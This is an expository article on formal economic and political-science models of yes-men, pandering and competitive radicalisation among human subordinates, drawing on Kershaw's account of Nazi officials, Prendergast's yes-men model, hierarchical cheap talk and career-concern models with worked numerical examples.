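# Formal models of yes-men, pandering and outbidding among subordinates

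## What the models explain and the terms they use

Economists and political scientists use formal models, which are mathematical descriptions of what each person wants and knows, to study people who work under someone with power over their pay, promotion or safety. Several models concern subordinates who tell or show a superior what the superior seems to want. A yes-man shifts a report closer to the superior's presumed opinion than the evidence warrants. A panderer recommends what an audience already favours, despite having private information against it, because the audience rewards that recommendation. In outbidding, rivals compete for the same audience's support, each trying to take a more extreme position or action than the other.

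Subordinates sometimes go further than anyone has ordered, which is harder to explain than obedience to a clear command. The models address why an official with a vague instruction, or none, would do more than the superior asked for, why colleagues would then try to do even more, and whether anything in the arrangement stops this escalation.

### Working towards the Führer

*Working Towards the Führer*, by the British historian Ian Kershaw (1993), is a well-known non-mathematical account of such a process. The title phrase comes from a routine speech given in February 1934 by Werner Willikens, a state secretary in the German food ministry. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly dictate everything from above, and that everyone had a duty to work towards the Führer "along the lines he would wish". He added that anyone who guessed Hitler's wishes wrongly would find out soon enough, while anyone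 who guessed correctly could expect sudden legal confirmation of what they had already done.

Kershaw argued that much of the regime ran this way. Hitler chaired no formal committees after the first years, wrote very little down and usually gave his sporadic directives by word of mouth, so officials had to guess what he wanted. In October 1938 Hans Lammers, the only link between Hitler and the ministries, was begging an adjutant for an audience. He had last been able to give Hitler a detailed report on 4 September.

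After Germany annexed western Poland in 1939, Hitler said he asked only that the regional party chiefs there be able to report, after ten years, that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster in West Prussia and Arthur Greiser in the Warthegau, fell into what Kershaw calls a competition in brutality to report it first. Hitler allegedly wanted the opposite. In May 1942 Greiser recommended killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis, and when others thought Hitler should decide, Greiser replied that there was no need to ask again. (The proposal ran into objections: it would be hard to keep secret, and it would make a gift to foreign propagandists.)

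The term for the larger pattern, "cumulative radicalisation", comes from the German historian Hans Mommsen. Kershaw (1995), in *The concept of “cumulative radicalisation”*, explained it as a build-up of forces inside the regime that constantly pushed each other into more radical measures. Mommsen (1997), in *Prof. Hans Mommsen*, an interview in Jerusalem, attributed much of it to missing institutions. The party chieftains were endlessly at odds, neither the party nor the state had a body where they could argue out their disputes, and rivals justified their ambitions by citing different orders from Hitler. Hitler also shielded radical antisemites from legal sanctions, so their zeal carried little personal risk. Both historians attribute the radicalisation to Hitler as well as to eager subordinates. Kershaw writes that Hitler repeatedly set the barbaric tone, and Mommsen says that Hitler's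 hatred of Jews underlay the whole escalation.

Kershaw contrasted this with Stalin's dictatorship. Stalin's methods were barbarous, but aims such as rapid industrialisation were limited and achievable. The Soviet regime drew back from some of its radicalism by the mid-1930s and settled into static repression after Stalin's death, although the great purges came after that first retreat and weaken the example. Kershaw could hardly imagine Nazism settling. Its goal of national redemption through racial empire had no end point, and after early 1938 it is difficult to see who was left to restrain it.

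### What writing the model down adds

In comparing the two regimes, Kershaw claims that Germany's could not stop, while the other could. His claim rests on five conditions that were all present in Germany at once: officials could guess the general direction, approval for moving that way was nearly certain, rivals were moving too, the goal had no end point, and nobody was in a position to say no. The history of a single regime can hardly show whether all five were necessary, because historians cannot observe the same officials with one condition missing.

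Epstein (2008) points out in *Why Model?* that anyone who imagines how a war or an epidemic would unfold is already running a model, but an implicit one whose assumptions are hidden and whose consistency is untested. In an explicit model, the assumptions are written down, so a reader can change one and work out what else changes, including where the process stops.

An official in Greiser's position might have had any of three motives. An official who wants only the superior's approval, and knows what the superior wants, has no reason to do more. If favour goes to whoever goes furthest, how far an official goes depends on the rival, and removing the rival should slow things down. Economists have modelled the Nazi bureaucracy in roughly this way. An official who believes in the cause should carry on even when the superior's wishes change. From outside, all three may behave alike until the superior's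 wishes or the rivalry changes. According to Mommsen, such a change came late in 1944, when Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, tried to stop the killing of Jews, and Adolf Eichmann, who managed the programme, continued it. A desire for approval alone does not explain this well, unless Eichmann was seeking Hitler's approval rather than Himmler's.

A model shows what follows from its assumptions. Archives, pay records or experiments are needed to establish whether those assumptions hold in a particular ministry, office or regime. A stopping point in a model is not a dated forecast. Epstein gives the example of plate tectonics, which explains earthquakes but does not predict when the next one will occur.

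### Principals, agents and what the principal cannot see

Most of the models use terms that economists developed to study contracts, largely in the 1970s. The principal is the person or body that delegates a task and rewards or punishes the agent, who carries it out. The agent knows or does things the principal cannot fully observe. Examples of a principal and an agent include a board and its chief executive, a client and a lawyer, and Hitler and Greiser. In *The Economics of Agency*, the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that such relationships are virtually universal in economic life.

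Sometimes the agent knows something about the world that the principal doesn't, which economists call hidden information. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes running into this problem at 23, as a planner for the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. Headquarters wanted data from its factories for a huge model to guide top management's investment decisions. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers to enter so that their own plans would get the money. After some months Holmström suggested abandoning the project, partly because the data were poor and partly because of this gaming.

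Hidden effort concerns what the agent does. In the simplest version, output x is effort e plus luck ε:

x = e + ε

A principal who sees an output of 10 cannot tell whether it came from an effort of 12 and bad luck of −2 or an effort of 8 and good luck of +2. So the principal offers pay s(x) that depends on output x and keeps the rest, x − s(x). The agent gets the value of the pay minus the personal burden of the effort e, u(s(x)) − c(e). Tying pay to output encourages effort but also exposes the agent to luck, and an agent who dislikes risk will want compensation for that.

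Holmström shows that when the agent chooses between high and low effort, the best contract depends on the probability of the observed output under high effort divided by its probability under low effort. An output three times as likely under high effort earns a bonus on top of the flat wage, while one only a third as likely brings a penalty. An extra piece of evidence is therefore worth including in the contract if and only if it adds information about what the agent did. In Holmström's example of burglary insurance, a break-in is evidence about the customer's precautions, so the customer should bear a fixed amount of the loss. If precautions do not affect how much damage the burglar does once inside, the size of the damage should not affect what the customer pays.

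All this assumes an output that both sides can measure, but much work, especially advice, has none. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures* counts an action as hidden if the principal cannot observe it or a court could not verify it. Without an objective measure, the principal has to base rewards on their own judgment, which economists call subjective evaluation. The agent then has a reason to study the principal's opinions as well as the task.

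### Beliefs and evidence

A prior is what someone believes before seeing new evidence, stated as a probability or an estimate. A signal is evidence that is informative but may be wrong. Bayesian updating combines the two, weighting each possibility by its prior probability and by how likely the signal would be if that possibility were true.

Suppose a director thinks a new product has a 70% chance of succeeding, and a market trial gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the product would succeed or fail. The trial comes back negative. Out of 100 such products, 70 would succeed, and the trial would wrongly reject 14 of them. The other 30 would fail, and the trial would rightly reject 24 of them. So 14 of the 38 rejected products would succeed, and the director's belief should fall from 70% to 14/38, or about 37%.

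If the trial is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 28/46, about 61%. An honest analyst who has that weaker result and shares the director's prior would still say that the product will probably succeed, so agreeing with the boss does not prove flattery. A report is distorted only to the extent that the prior and the evidence together do not justify it, and an outsider who sees the report but not the evidence will struggle to measure that distortion.

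Economists also use "signal" for an action that someone takes to reveal something about themselves. An official who volunteers for a compromising task may be signalling loyalty. Volunteering is convincing to the extent that a disloyal official would have had too much to lose by doing it.

### Equilibrium and strategic complements

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no one can gain by changing only their own strategy. It need not be the outcome anyone would choose for the group. In the equilibrium of Holmström's model, the principal designed the contract and so already knows that the agent will work hard, and learns nothing new about effort from the output. Pay must still vary with output, because under a flat wage the agent would do better to slack.

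Flattery can trap people in a similar way. A superior who expects inflated praise may learn to discount it and so avoid being deceived, but subordinates may still have to keep inflating their praise because plain praise would now sound like criticism.

Actions are strategic complements if an increase by one agent makes it worthwhile for others to do more. For example, employees may stay late because their colleagues do. The historian Kershaw describes the same relation in his account of cumulative radicalisation, in which forces inside the regime pushed each other on.

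### What subordinates distort and where it ends

In some of the models, the subordinate, or agent, has evidence but reports something else or nothing. Mommsen gives an example from the top of the Nazi state. After the SS statistician Richard Korherr compiled figures on the killing of Europe's Jews, Himmler sent the report back so that Korherr could remove a term that was already a euphemism. Himmler then withheld even the revised version, apparently because Hitler disliked being confronted directly with the facts.

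In other models, distortion arises because people copy each other, even if nobody is trying to flatter anyone. For example, a hiring committee's members might speak in turn, with the first two backing a candidate. The third has a mildly unfavourable impression but reasons that the first two must have seen something, and so backs the candidate as well. Everyone after that does the same, so ten votes may reflect the evidence of only two members. Economists call this an informational cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy those who acted before them.

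The remaining models concern how far subordinates go, as when Forster and Greiser raced each other. Each subordinate may know exactly what the superior asked for and exceed it anyway, to win a promotion or to look more loyal than a rival. This can happen without anyone lying or holding a mistaken belief.

An adviser whose reward depends on sounding right to a minister may distort a report towards the minister's belief, but not beyond it. If the evidence points to a harvest of 60 tonnes and the minister expects 100, the adviser may report 80 or 95. The adviser will not report 120, because that would overshoot the minister's opinion. The distortion can still do a lot of damage, but its limit changes only if the minister's opinion does.

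Rivalry removes that ceiling, but other limits may still apply. Suppose two officials each do 10 units of some harsh measure for their own reasons, and each adds half of what the other did in the previous round. Their levels run 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and eventually settle at 20. This is distortion at a finite excess. The level is stable, but it is twice what either would have done alone and perhaps well beyond what the superior wanted. If each instead adds all of what the other did, the levels run 10, 20, 30, 40 and never settle. This is runaway escalation, growth in extremity that continues until an outside limit stops it, such as exhausted resources or a lost war.

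The officials' actions are strategic complements in both cases, so mutual provocation is not enough to produce runaway escalation. The outcome depends on how strongly each official responds to the other, and finding the conditions that determine that strength takes some analysis. The early rounds are a poor guide, because an observer who sees a rise from 10 to 15 cannot tell whether the next figure will be 17.5 or 25.

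In Kershaw's account, the Third Reich looks like a runaway process that only defeat stopped. Yet some radical measures met resistance. According to Mommsen, Hitler rejected Himmler's demand in 1942 to break up the mixed marriages that had protected some Jews from deportation, and the Gestapo later gave way to a public protest in Berlin's Rosenstrasse over the arrest of Jews in such marriages. The regime may therefore have had no stopping point, or defeat may have come before it reached one.

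## Agreeing with the boss when the boss's judgment sets the pay

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows how a subordinate can become a yes-man without having a rival, a cause or much to fear. It starts from an ordinary office problem, in which a manager wants a worker to put in effort but cannot observe it, and has only a personal opinion to judge the result by. The manager wants the truth rather than flattery, and offers a reward that seems a sensible way to get it.

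### How paying for effort produces agreement

The manager (the principal) needs to estimate a number, such as how far a new product's sales will be above or below the company's forecast. The worker can research the question, and more effort produces a more accurate signal. The manager already has a rough estimate. If the true figure will never be known, or will be known too late to use in setting pay, the manager can check the worker's report only against that rough estimate.

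A report close to the manager's own estimate is evidence of effort, because two people who have both looked carefully at the same thing tend to reach similar answers, while someone who made up a number will usually be further off. In Prendergast's model, as de Bettignies and Zabojnik (2013) describe it in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations*, the worker earns a reward when the report is close enough to the manager's estimate. This becomes a problem when the worker has some idea of what that estimate is.

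A small example contains the whole argument. Let the truth have mean 0 and variance 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The worker's signal s equals the truth plus noise, and the manager's estimate m equals the truth plus separate noise, each of variance 1. The worker may also pick up a hint l, perhaps from a remark in a meeting, which equals m plus further noise of variance 1. The manager pays more the smaller the squared gap between the report and m. (A fixed bonus for landing within some distance of m would lead to the same reports.)

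The prior and the signal are equally reliable, so the best estimate of the truth for a worker without the hint is halfway between them, 0.5s. That is also the worker's best guess of the manager's estimate, because the worker doesn't know whether the manager has erred upwards or downwards. The worker therefore earns the most by reporting honestly, as the manager intended.

With the hint, the two come apart. As evidence about the truth, l is poor, because it carries both the manager's error and the noise in the hint, a total variance of 2. Bayesian updating weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The prior gets 1, s gets 1 and l gets 0.5, for a total of 2.5. Dividing by that total gives

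honest estimate = 0.4s + 0.2l

As evidence about the manager's opinion, l is much better. The best weights on s and l, call them a and b, leave a miss that is unrelated to either piece of evidence. That condition yields two equations, 2a + b = 1 and a + 3b = 2, and their solution is

best match to the manager = 0.2s + 0.6l

Suppose the research points to strong sales (s = 2), but the manager has sounded gloomy (l = −1). The worker's honest estimate is 0.6, which is above the forecast. But the manager seems to expect bad news, so the worker reports −0.2, which is below the forecast but pays best.

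| Report | Average squared gap from the manager's estimate | Average squared gap from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4s + 0.2l (honest) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.2s + 0.6l (conforming) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Conforming cuts the gap that the manager pays for by 40% and doubles the one the manager cares about.

Even a manager who knows the worker's formula exactly can only partly correct for this. The manager knows m and can subtract its contribution from the report, but does not know the noise in the hint, and the conforming worker has given the hint three times the weight of the research. Working alone, the manager would estimate the truth with an error variance of 0.5. An honest report lowers that to about 0.36, but a conforming one lowers it only to about 0.48, so conforming removes five-sixths of the report's value.

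### Weaker incentives and more decisions at the top

The hint also reduces the worker's reward for doing the research. Without the hint, research lowers the expected squared gap from 2 to 1.5. A worker who has the hint can get it down to 0.67 without any research, and doing the research lowers it only to 0.6. At the same bonus rate, research now earns the worker about 0.07 instead of 0.5, so the manager would have to raise the rate to seven and a half times its original level to keep the worker equally motivated.

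Prendergast found that firms may do better to give up incentive pay. Under a flat wage, the worker gains nothing by slanting the report towards the manager's view, but also gains nothing by working hard, so the firm gets more honesty and less effort. A flat wage should work best where people pick up useful knowledge in the ordinary course of the job and the firm mainly needs them to pass it on. The inefficiency in Prendergast's model arises even when workers don't mind risk, whereas economists usually explain weak incentives by workers' dislike of risk, as in Holmström's account of output and luck.

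He also concluded that conformity is likely to make decisions more centralized. In the worked example, asking the worker is worth a sixth of what it would be if the worker were honest. If asking takes any time, the manager will more often decide alone. Yes-men may therefore be the reason a manager never consults anyone, even though from outside the manager's autocratic style seems to have produced them. In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins find a similar excess of agreement in a model of promotion contests when the supervisor's opinion is strong and little information arrives later.

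### A contract for integrity

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied to Prendergast that a well-designed contract gets the worker both to exert effort and to report truthfully, though his result seems to force a firm to choose between the two. Under this contract, which they call an integrity contract, the parties reach the first best, the outcome they could have had if nothing were hidden.

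The worked example shows roughly how that could be possible. So far the worker has reported a single number, which the manager uses both to learn about the product and to set the bonus. Suppose the manager instead asks for s and l separately, promises to calculate 0.2s + 0.6l from the answers, and pays according to how close the result is to m. The worker then can't do better than to report both truthfully, because the manager's calculation already does the conforming that the worker would otherwise do. The bonus still rewards research, and the manager learns the true s, which can be combined with m to reduce the error variance to 0.33.

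This kind of scheme is awkward for both sides. The worker has to tell the manager, in effect, both what they found and what they think the manager wants to hear. The manager has to record m before reading the answers, because otherwise the manager would be tempted to change it afterwards to avoid paying the bonus. Both have to know how noisy each source is, since the weights depend on it. The bonus must also be steep, for the reason already given.

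The scheme also removes the reason to lie without giving the worker a reason to tell the truth. The worker who saw s = 2 and l = −1 could claim to have seen s = −1 and l = 0. Both pairs produce −0.2, so a worker who would rather not contradict a gloomy manager can lie without lowering the expected bonus. A larger bonus doesn't help. Workers with either pair of signals have identical expectations about m, so no payment that depends only on m and the worker's answers can make both prefer the truth.

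### Bosses who make their opinions known

In *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson praised Prendergast's model but thought it missed a key feature of real yes-men, whose bosses typically make their opinions clear and let subordinates confer. A manager in the model should hide any opinion until the last possible moment. In the worked example, a manager who announces m in advance will get m back, and the worker has no reason to do any research. When several workers study the same question, the manager can also compare their reports, and so should try to stop them from talking to each other.

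Hanson suggested that some of this is a display of dominance. A more interesting reason is that managers are judged by their own bosses. A senior executive judging a manager will look at whether the manager's opinions match the executive's own and those of the manager's staff. A manager whose whole team disagrees with them looks incompetent, so the manager makes sure the team knows what to think. The manager also keeps up an appearance of welcoming independent views, because openly suppressing them would look incompetent too.

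The senior executive could probably detect the pretence easily. But the executive may have appointed the manager, and also answers to someone, so exposing the pretence could hurt the executive. Even a chief executive has investors, customers and suppliers to impress.

Hanson's argument rests on observation of office life rather than data, but it fits a result from Prendergast and Topel's *Favoritism in Organizations* (1993). They studied supervisors who reward their favourites. A firm could counter this by checking supervisors' decisions directly, but one problem they identify is that such checks create yes-men. They expect firms to prefer indirect measures, such as bureaucratic rules for allocating rewards, wages tied to jobs, and pay that responds less to performance.

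A manager may also speak first for a more innocent reason, to save the worker from rediscovering what the manager already knows. De Bettignies and Zabojnik built a model around this trade-off. Their worker benefits only if the manager's final estimate is close enough to the true value for the project to go ahead. A drug company's trials, for example, might show whether its design was close enough to a safe and effective one. Because the benefit depends on the estimate's accuracy, the worker gains nothing by echoing the manager.

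Even so, the manager may want to withhold information. Once the worker knows that the manager has good information, extra research makes less difference to whether the project succeeds, so the worker may slack. Sharing benefits the manager only if it makes the worker's research sufficiently easier. De Bettignies and Zabojnik found that a more precise signal makes the manager less willing to share it. They also found that workers hold back effort even when the manager really does know nothing, because they know that informed managers sometimes pretend to know nothing. A manager who could make a binding promise in advance would promise to share more often.

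Some workers may instead want to disagree with the boss. In *Yes-Men and No-Men*, Kim and Ryu describe a worker who alone knows how accurate their own information is. Such a worker may disobey an instruction in order to look able, since only someone with good information could safely ignore the boss. Whether workers tend to agree or disobey may depend on how much their organization values cleverness or cooperation.

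### An experiment with flattery

Outsiders rarely know what a subordinate thought before learning the boss's opinion, which makes yes-men hard to study in real firms. Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), in *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, avoided this problem by recording everyone's opinions first. In a laboratory in Lyon, 500 engineering and business students rated, on a scale from 1 to 100, a naïve painting, a piece of reggae music, a proposal for a carbon tax and a proposal to regularize illegal immigrants. Then 125 became managers and 375 workers, in groups of one manager and three workers that changed every round.

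In each round, the workers learned the manager's opinion on one of the four topics and answered two general-knowledge questions. The manager could look up every worker's score and opinion at no cost, then gave 10 points to one worker and 5 to each of the others. The manager received 12 points regardless.

Robin and colleagues ran this experiment in three versions. In the baseline, workers could not change their opinions. In the ingratiation version, they could revise an opinion before the manager saw it, and the manager knew that they could. In the random version, they could also revise, but a random draw assigned the prizes, so the hope of winning could not explain any shift towards the manager. The table covers cases where the worker and manager disagreed at the start.

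| | Manager chose the winner | Random draw chose the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Worker moved towards the manager | 57% | 32% |
| Worker did not move | 37% | 60% |
| Worker moved away | 6% | 8% |
| Worker matched the manager exactly | 11% | 5% |
| Average share of the gap closed | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The last row leaves out workers who moved away. A worker at 40 who faced a manager at 80 and reported 60 would score 0.5 for closing half the gap. Robin and colleagues call most of the conformity strategic. That is true of its size, by a small margin, but less clear for its frequency, since 32% of workers moved towards the manager when they had nothing to gain. Workers moved less on opinions they had said mattered to them.

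In the baseline, having the best quiz score raised a worker's chance of winning by about 32 percentage points, and having the opinion closest to the manager's raised it by about 22. When managers knew that workers could fake agreement, they gave it less weight but didn't ignore it, and the effect of the closest opinion fell to about 10 points. Of the 71 managers whose habits the researchers could estimate, 24 responded to both scores and opinions, and 11 responded to opinions alone.

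The experiment tests something a little different from Prendergast's model, in which the manager rewards agreement because it is the best available evidence of effort. The managers in the experiment could see the scores, and a taste for reggae isn't evidence of general knowledge, so they seem to have favoured people who resembled them. That suggests a boss may reward agreement even when better evidence is available. But the stakes were tiny, since the winner of a round gained only an extra 5 points, worth about 28 cents.

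Robin and colleagues also tested some remedies. When revising an opinion cost the worker 1 point, the share of workers who kept their original opinion rose from 37% to 64%. Managers gave more weight to performance when their pay depended on their workers' scores, but the workers flattered them just as much as before.

### What reaches the top of a hierarchy

In a hierarchy, a report may pass through several people who each have a reason to slant it. Suppose the engineers on a project think it will take 20 months, while the chief executive believes it will take 10. The report passes through five levels of managers, who each move the figure they receive 30% of the way towards the chief executive's belief. The estimate goes from 20 months to 17, 14.9, 13.4, 12.4 and finally 11.7.

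Each layer keeps 70% of the remaining gap, so after five layers the share of the original news that survives is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

The real delay is ten months, but the chief executive hears of less than two. Nobody along the way has told an enormous lie, since the first manager cuts three months from the reported delay and the last cuts about three weeks.

However many layers there are, the report never falls below 10 months, because the superior's belief is still the limit, as it was for the minister's adviser. (Targets that grow as each layer of government passes them down, as among Chinese local officials, involve competition and have no such ceiling.)

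A chief executive who knew that each layer shaded the delay by 30% could divide the reported 1.7 months by 0.17 and recover the original ten. In practice, the executive has to guess the rate. If it could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, the same report is consistent with a true delay of anywhere from about 5 months to nearly 22, so information is lost even when the executive knows that every layer shades the report.

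The 30% rule is mechanical, however, and real managers may adjust to what those above and below them are doing. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, studied a chain of people who each want to influence the final decision and can say anything without penalty. In equilibria where nobody randomizes what they say, the order of the intermediaries does not affect the outcome, and passing a message through them cannot improve on direct communication. Both results can fail when people randomize, so an intermediary may improve communication, which never happens under the 30% rule.

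*Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (2022) models a chain from an entry-level worker to a chief executive who faces a yes-or-no decision. However long the chain is, a few pivotal people determine how much information gets through, and both their preferences and their positions matter. Adding a layer of people who aren't pivotal loses no information, whereas under the 30% rule every layer loses some. The right choice of vice president can remove the inefficiency, almost regardless of who else is in the chain.

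The analysis can also focus on equilibria in which every intermediary passes on everything they receive, unaltered. Any information loss then happens at the bottom, where the worker tailors the message to what the people above will let through.

*Designing Communication Hierarchies* (Migrow, 2018) finds that a manager whose employees have different preferences from the manager's own should group together those with similar biases. All three models concern people who want to steer a decision rather than win the boss's approval, so they are better guides to when a hierarchy loses information than to how badly yes-men will distort it.

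### Why a chief executive doesn't just ask the engineers

Many organizations discourage employees from talking to anyone above their immediate superior, even though bypassing layers of management is the simplest way to avoid the problems those layers cause. In *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, Friebel and Raith (2001) argue that firms do this partly to protect managers from their own subordinates. A mediocre manager has reason to worry if a brilliant deputy can talk to the chief executive, and can avoid that danger by hiring a mediocre deputy instead.

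The model has a principal, a manager and a worker. The manager influences how good the worker is likely to be. The pair then produce a good or bad result, which the principal sees. If the worker is good and the manager isn't, the worker tries to tell the principal, and the message gets through with probability φ. The principal promotes the worker if the message arrives. If no message arrives, the principal keeps the manager after a good result.

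Suppose a weak manager's unit succeeds 50% of the time with a good worker and 30% of the time with a bad one. If φ, the chance that the message gets through, is zero, hiring a good worker raises the manager's chance of keeping the job from 30% to 50%. If φ is one half, a manager with a good worker keeps the job only when the unit succeeds and the message fails to get through, which happens 25% of the time. A bad worker is then the safer choice, because the manager still keeps the job 30% of the time. The two choices are equally safe at φ = 0.4, and a firm that opens its channels further than that gives weak managers a reason to prefer bad workers.

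Closing the channel makes weak managers harder to find, so firms shouldn't always do it. Friebel and Raith show that full openness, partial openness and none can each be best. They expect more restriction where senior management cannot easily monitor hiring, where good recruits are costly to find, and where employees wait a long time for the rewards of promotion. Firms can also reduce the threat by guaranteeing managers' jobs, as universities do, or by promoting able subordinates into other units.

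Friebel and Raith cite a survey of 305 firms in which only 9% had subordinates appraise their managers. That fits their account, though fear of retaliation by the manager would also explain it. In their model, the worker's message is about who is good at the job, not how the project is going. But a rule against going over the manager's head blocks both kinds of information, so a firm that adopts it to encourage good hiring may also leave the chief executive believing the 11.7-month figure.

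### A ruler who steers by false reports

So far the distortion has affected only what the superior believes. It can have further consequences if the superior acts on the report, as Putkaradze (2024) shows in *The Dictator's Dilemma*. The title refers to a ruler who is powerful enough to frighten every adviser and therefore cannot find out what is going on.

Putkaradze's ruler has a plan, such as a yearly grain target, and tries to correct any departure from it. Let v be the true deviation from the plan and e the accumulated error in what the advisers report, so that the ruler sees v − e. The simplest version of the model is

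dv = α(−v + e)dt + σdW

de = −k g(e, v)dt

In the first equation, α is the strength of the ruler's corrections and σdW stands for random shocks such as bad weather. In the second, k sets how fast the reports deteriorate, and g is never negative, so the lie never shrinks.

Suppose the plan is 100 tonnes, the harvest is 90 and the advisers report 98. Then v is −10 and e is −8, so the ruler sees a shortfall of only 2 tonnes and corrects only for that. If the lie stays at 8 tonnes and there are no new shocks, the harvest will settle at 92, because the advisers will then report 100 and the ruler will stop correcting. If the lie grows to 20 tonnes, the harvest will drift down towards 80, while the reports stay around 100. In Putkaradze's results, control works for a few months to a year and then decays over many years, while the ruler still thinks the government is doing a reasonable, if imperfect,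 job.

The reports stay close to what the ruler wants to hear, while conditions in the country move further and further from what the reports describe. An observer who looked only at the flattery would see no escalation.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that advisers never become more truthful. Putkaradze argues that if an adviser started telling the truth, the ruler would see a sudden collapse. The adviser would have to admit to past lies or appear incompetent, and might lose the job or worse. This is plausible when the lie is large. When both the lie and the real deviation are small, an adviser can return to the truth unnoticed because ordinary fluctuations hide the change, and Putkaradze finds that the system is more stable if advisers do so. A new adviser could also tell the truth and blame a predecessor.

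Putkaradze matches the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. The data are only thirteen annual figures from one country, and the state was also forcing peasants onto collective farms during this period, so the match cannot establish how much of the damage came from false reports.

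## Telling an audience what it believes to protect a reputation

In Prendergast's model, the worker agrees with the manager because the worker's bonus depends on the manager's opinion. Many advisers and officials have no such contract. An adviser on a fixed salary loses nothing this year by giving a minister an unwelcome forecast, but the minister will judge the adviser and decide whether to ask again. Economists call these incentives career concerns: a person's present actions affect what others believe about their ability or loyalty. Someone with career concerns may pander, endorsing what the audience already favours, to look able or well-intentioned.

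Gersen and Stephenson (2014), in *Over-Accountability*, trace this problem to the audience's lack of information. Even a fully rational principal who can't tell good decisions from bad will sometimes reward the bad ones, and holding the agent to account then makes the agent behave worse.

### Why a weak expert gives the expected answer

Suppose a city council asks an engineer whether an old bridge needs only repair (state A) or must be replaced (state B). Everyone initially believes there is a 70% chance that repair is enough. Half of all engineers are able and always know the answer. The rest are weak, and their evidence is right 75% of the time. Engineers know which group they belong to, but the council doesn't.

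If everyone reports honestly, able engineers recommend repair 70% of the time. Weak engineers do so only 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), because their errors sometimes hide the likelier answer. A recommendation to repair is therefore weak evidence of ability, and Bayesian updating gives

P(able | says repair) = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.30) ≈ 0.54

P(able | says replace) = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20) ≈ 0.43

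The council's belief was 50% before the engineer spoke. A weak engineer whose evidence favours replacement thinks there is about a 56% chance that it is needed, but will look better by recommending repair.

So engineers won't all be honest if the council expects them to be. But if every weak engineer suppressed evidence for replacement, only able engineers would ever recommend it. Recommending replacement would then prove ability, which would give weak engineers a reason to recommend it too. In equilibrium, weak engineers suppress such evidence a quarter of the time. They then recommend repair exactly as often as able engineers do, so neither answer affects anyone's reputation. This pandering lowers weak engineers' accuracy only slightly, from 75% to about 74%.

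In another, much worse equilibrium, every engineer recommends repair, and the council would take a recommendation to replace the bridge as a sign of incompetence. The council never tests this belief, because no one recommends replacement. Even an able engineer who knows that the bridge must be replaced recommends repair. The advice is right 70% of the time, no more often than if the council had chosen repair without asking. Honest advice would be right 87.5% of the time.

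Suppose the council learns the truth before judging the engineer. An engineer who was wrong must be weak, while one who was right is able with probability 1/(1 + 0.75), or about 0.57. The table shows the expected reputation of a weak engineer whose evidence favours replacement, if the council expects honesty.

| Recommendation | Council sees only the recommendation | Council also learns the truth |
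|---|---|---|
| Repair (what the council expects) | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Replace (what the evidence favours) | 0.43 | 0.32 |

Honesty is again the better choice, but its advantage is smaller than the advantage of pandering when the truth stays hidden. The weak engineer prefers honesty only if the truth has at least a 61% chance of emerging in time.

### Seeing the decision and seeing the result

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that the council's effort to find out as much as possible about its engineers can backfire, because learning how a decision turned out has a different effect from learning what the decision was.

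In Prat's example, two states are equally likely. A good agent always recognizes one of them but can only guess when the other occurs, and a bad agent guesses in both. Suppose the agents are investment analysts, and good ones always recognize a coming boom. An analyst who receives evidence of a boom is good with probability 3/5, and one who receives evidence of a slump is good with probability 1/3. If a client expects honesty and sees both the bet and the result, the client will believe the analyst is good with the following probabilities.

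| | Boom follows | Slump follows |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst bet on a boom | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Analyst bet on a slump | 0 | 1/2 |

Betting on a boom never makes an analyst look worse and sometimes makes them look better, so analysts always bet on a boom, whatever their evidence. They are right half the time, and the client learns nothing about who is good. If the client sees only whether the bet succeeded, the client puts the chance that an analyst is good at 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. Analysts then want to be right, so they follow their evidence and succeed 5/8 of the time.

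These analysts are imitating what a good analyst would be more likely to say. They aren't echoing a prior belief, because neither state was more likely beforehand. Knowing the result was enough to keep the bridge engineers honest because able engineers recognize both states equally well. In Prat's example, analysts stay honest under full disclosure if good analysts also identify slumps correctly at least three-quarters of the time.

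But a promise not to look at the decision is hard to keep, because the principal always gains by looking once the agent has acted. Prat finds that the temptation is greatest in the cases where the promise is most useful.

Only the fear of failure deters conformity in this model, so a principal who is more likely to see results can see more of the decisions without encouraging conformity. Prat infers that governments shouldn't disclose decisions before their consequences are visible. At the time, more than 30 countries had open-government codes, all of which allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. Prat also cites evidence that American pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds, even though professionals watched the pension managers more closely and discussed strategy with them. That fits the model, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

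### Experts who contradict their audience

A small change to the bridge example gives engineers a reason to contradict what the audience believes instead of pandering to it. If the chance that repair will be enough is 80% instead of 70%, a weak engineer with evidence for replacement still thinks there is a 57% chance that repair will be enough, so an honest weak engineer always recommends repair. Only able engineers would then recommend replacement, so anyone who recommends it and turns out to be right must be able.

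If the audience will later learn the truth, a weak engineer who recommends repair has a 57% chance of being right, which would earn a reputation of 0.50. Recommending replacement has only a 43% chance of being right but would earn a reputation of 1. The expected reputations are 0.29 for repair and 0.43 for replacement, so the engineer recommends a replacement that is probably unnecessary. Revealing the truth therefore doesn't ensure honest advice. Contradicting the audience becomes less impressive as more weak engineers do it, and in equilibrium slightly over half of those with this evidence recommend replacement.

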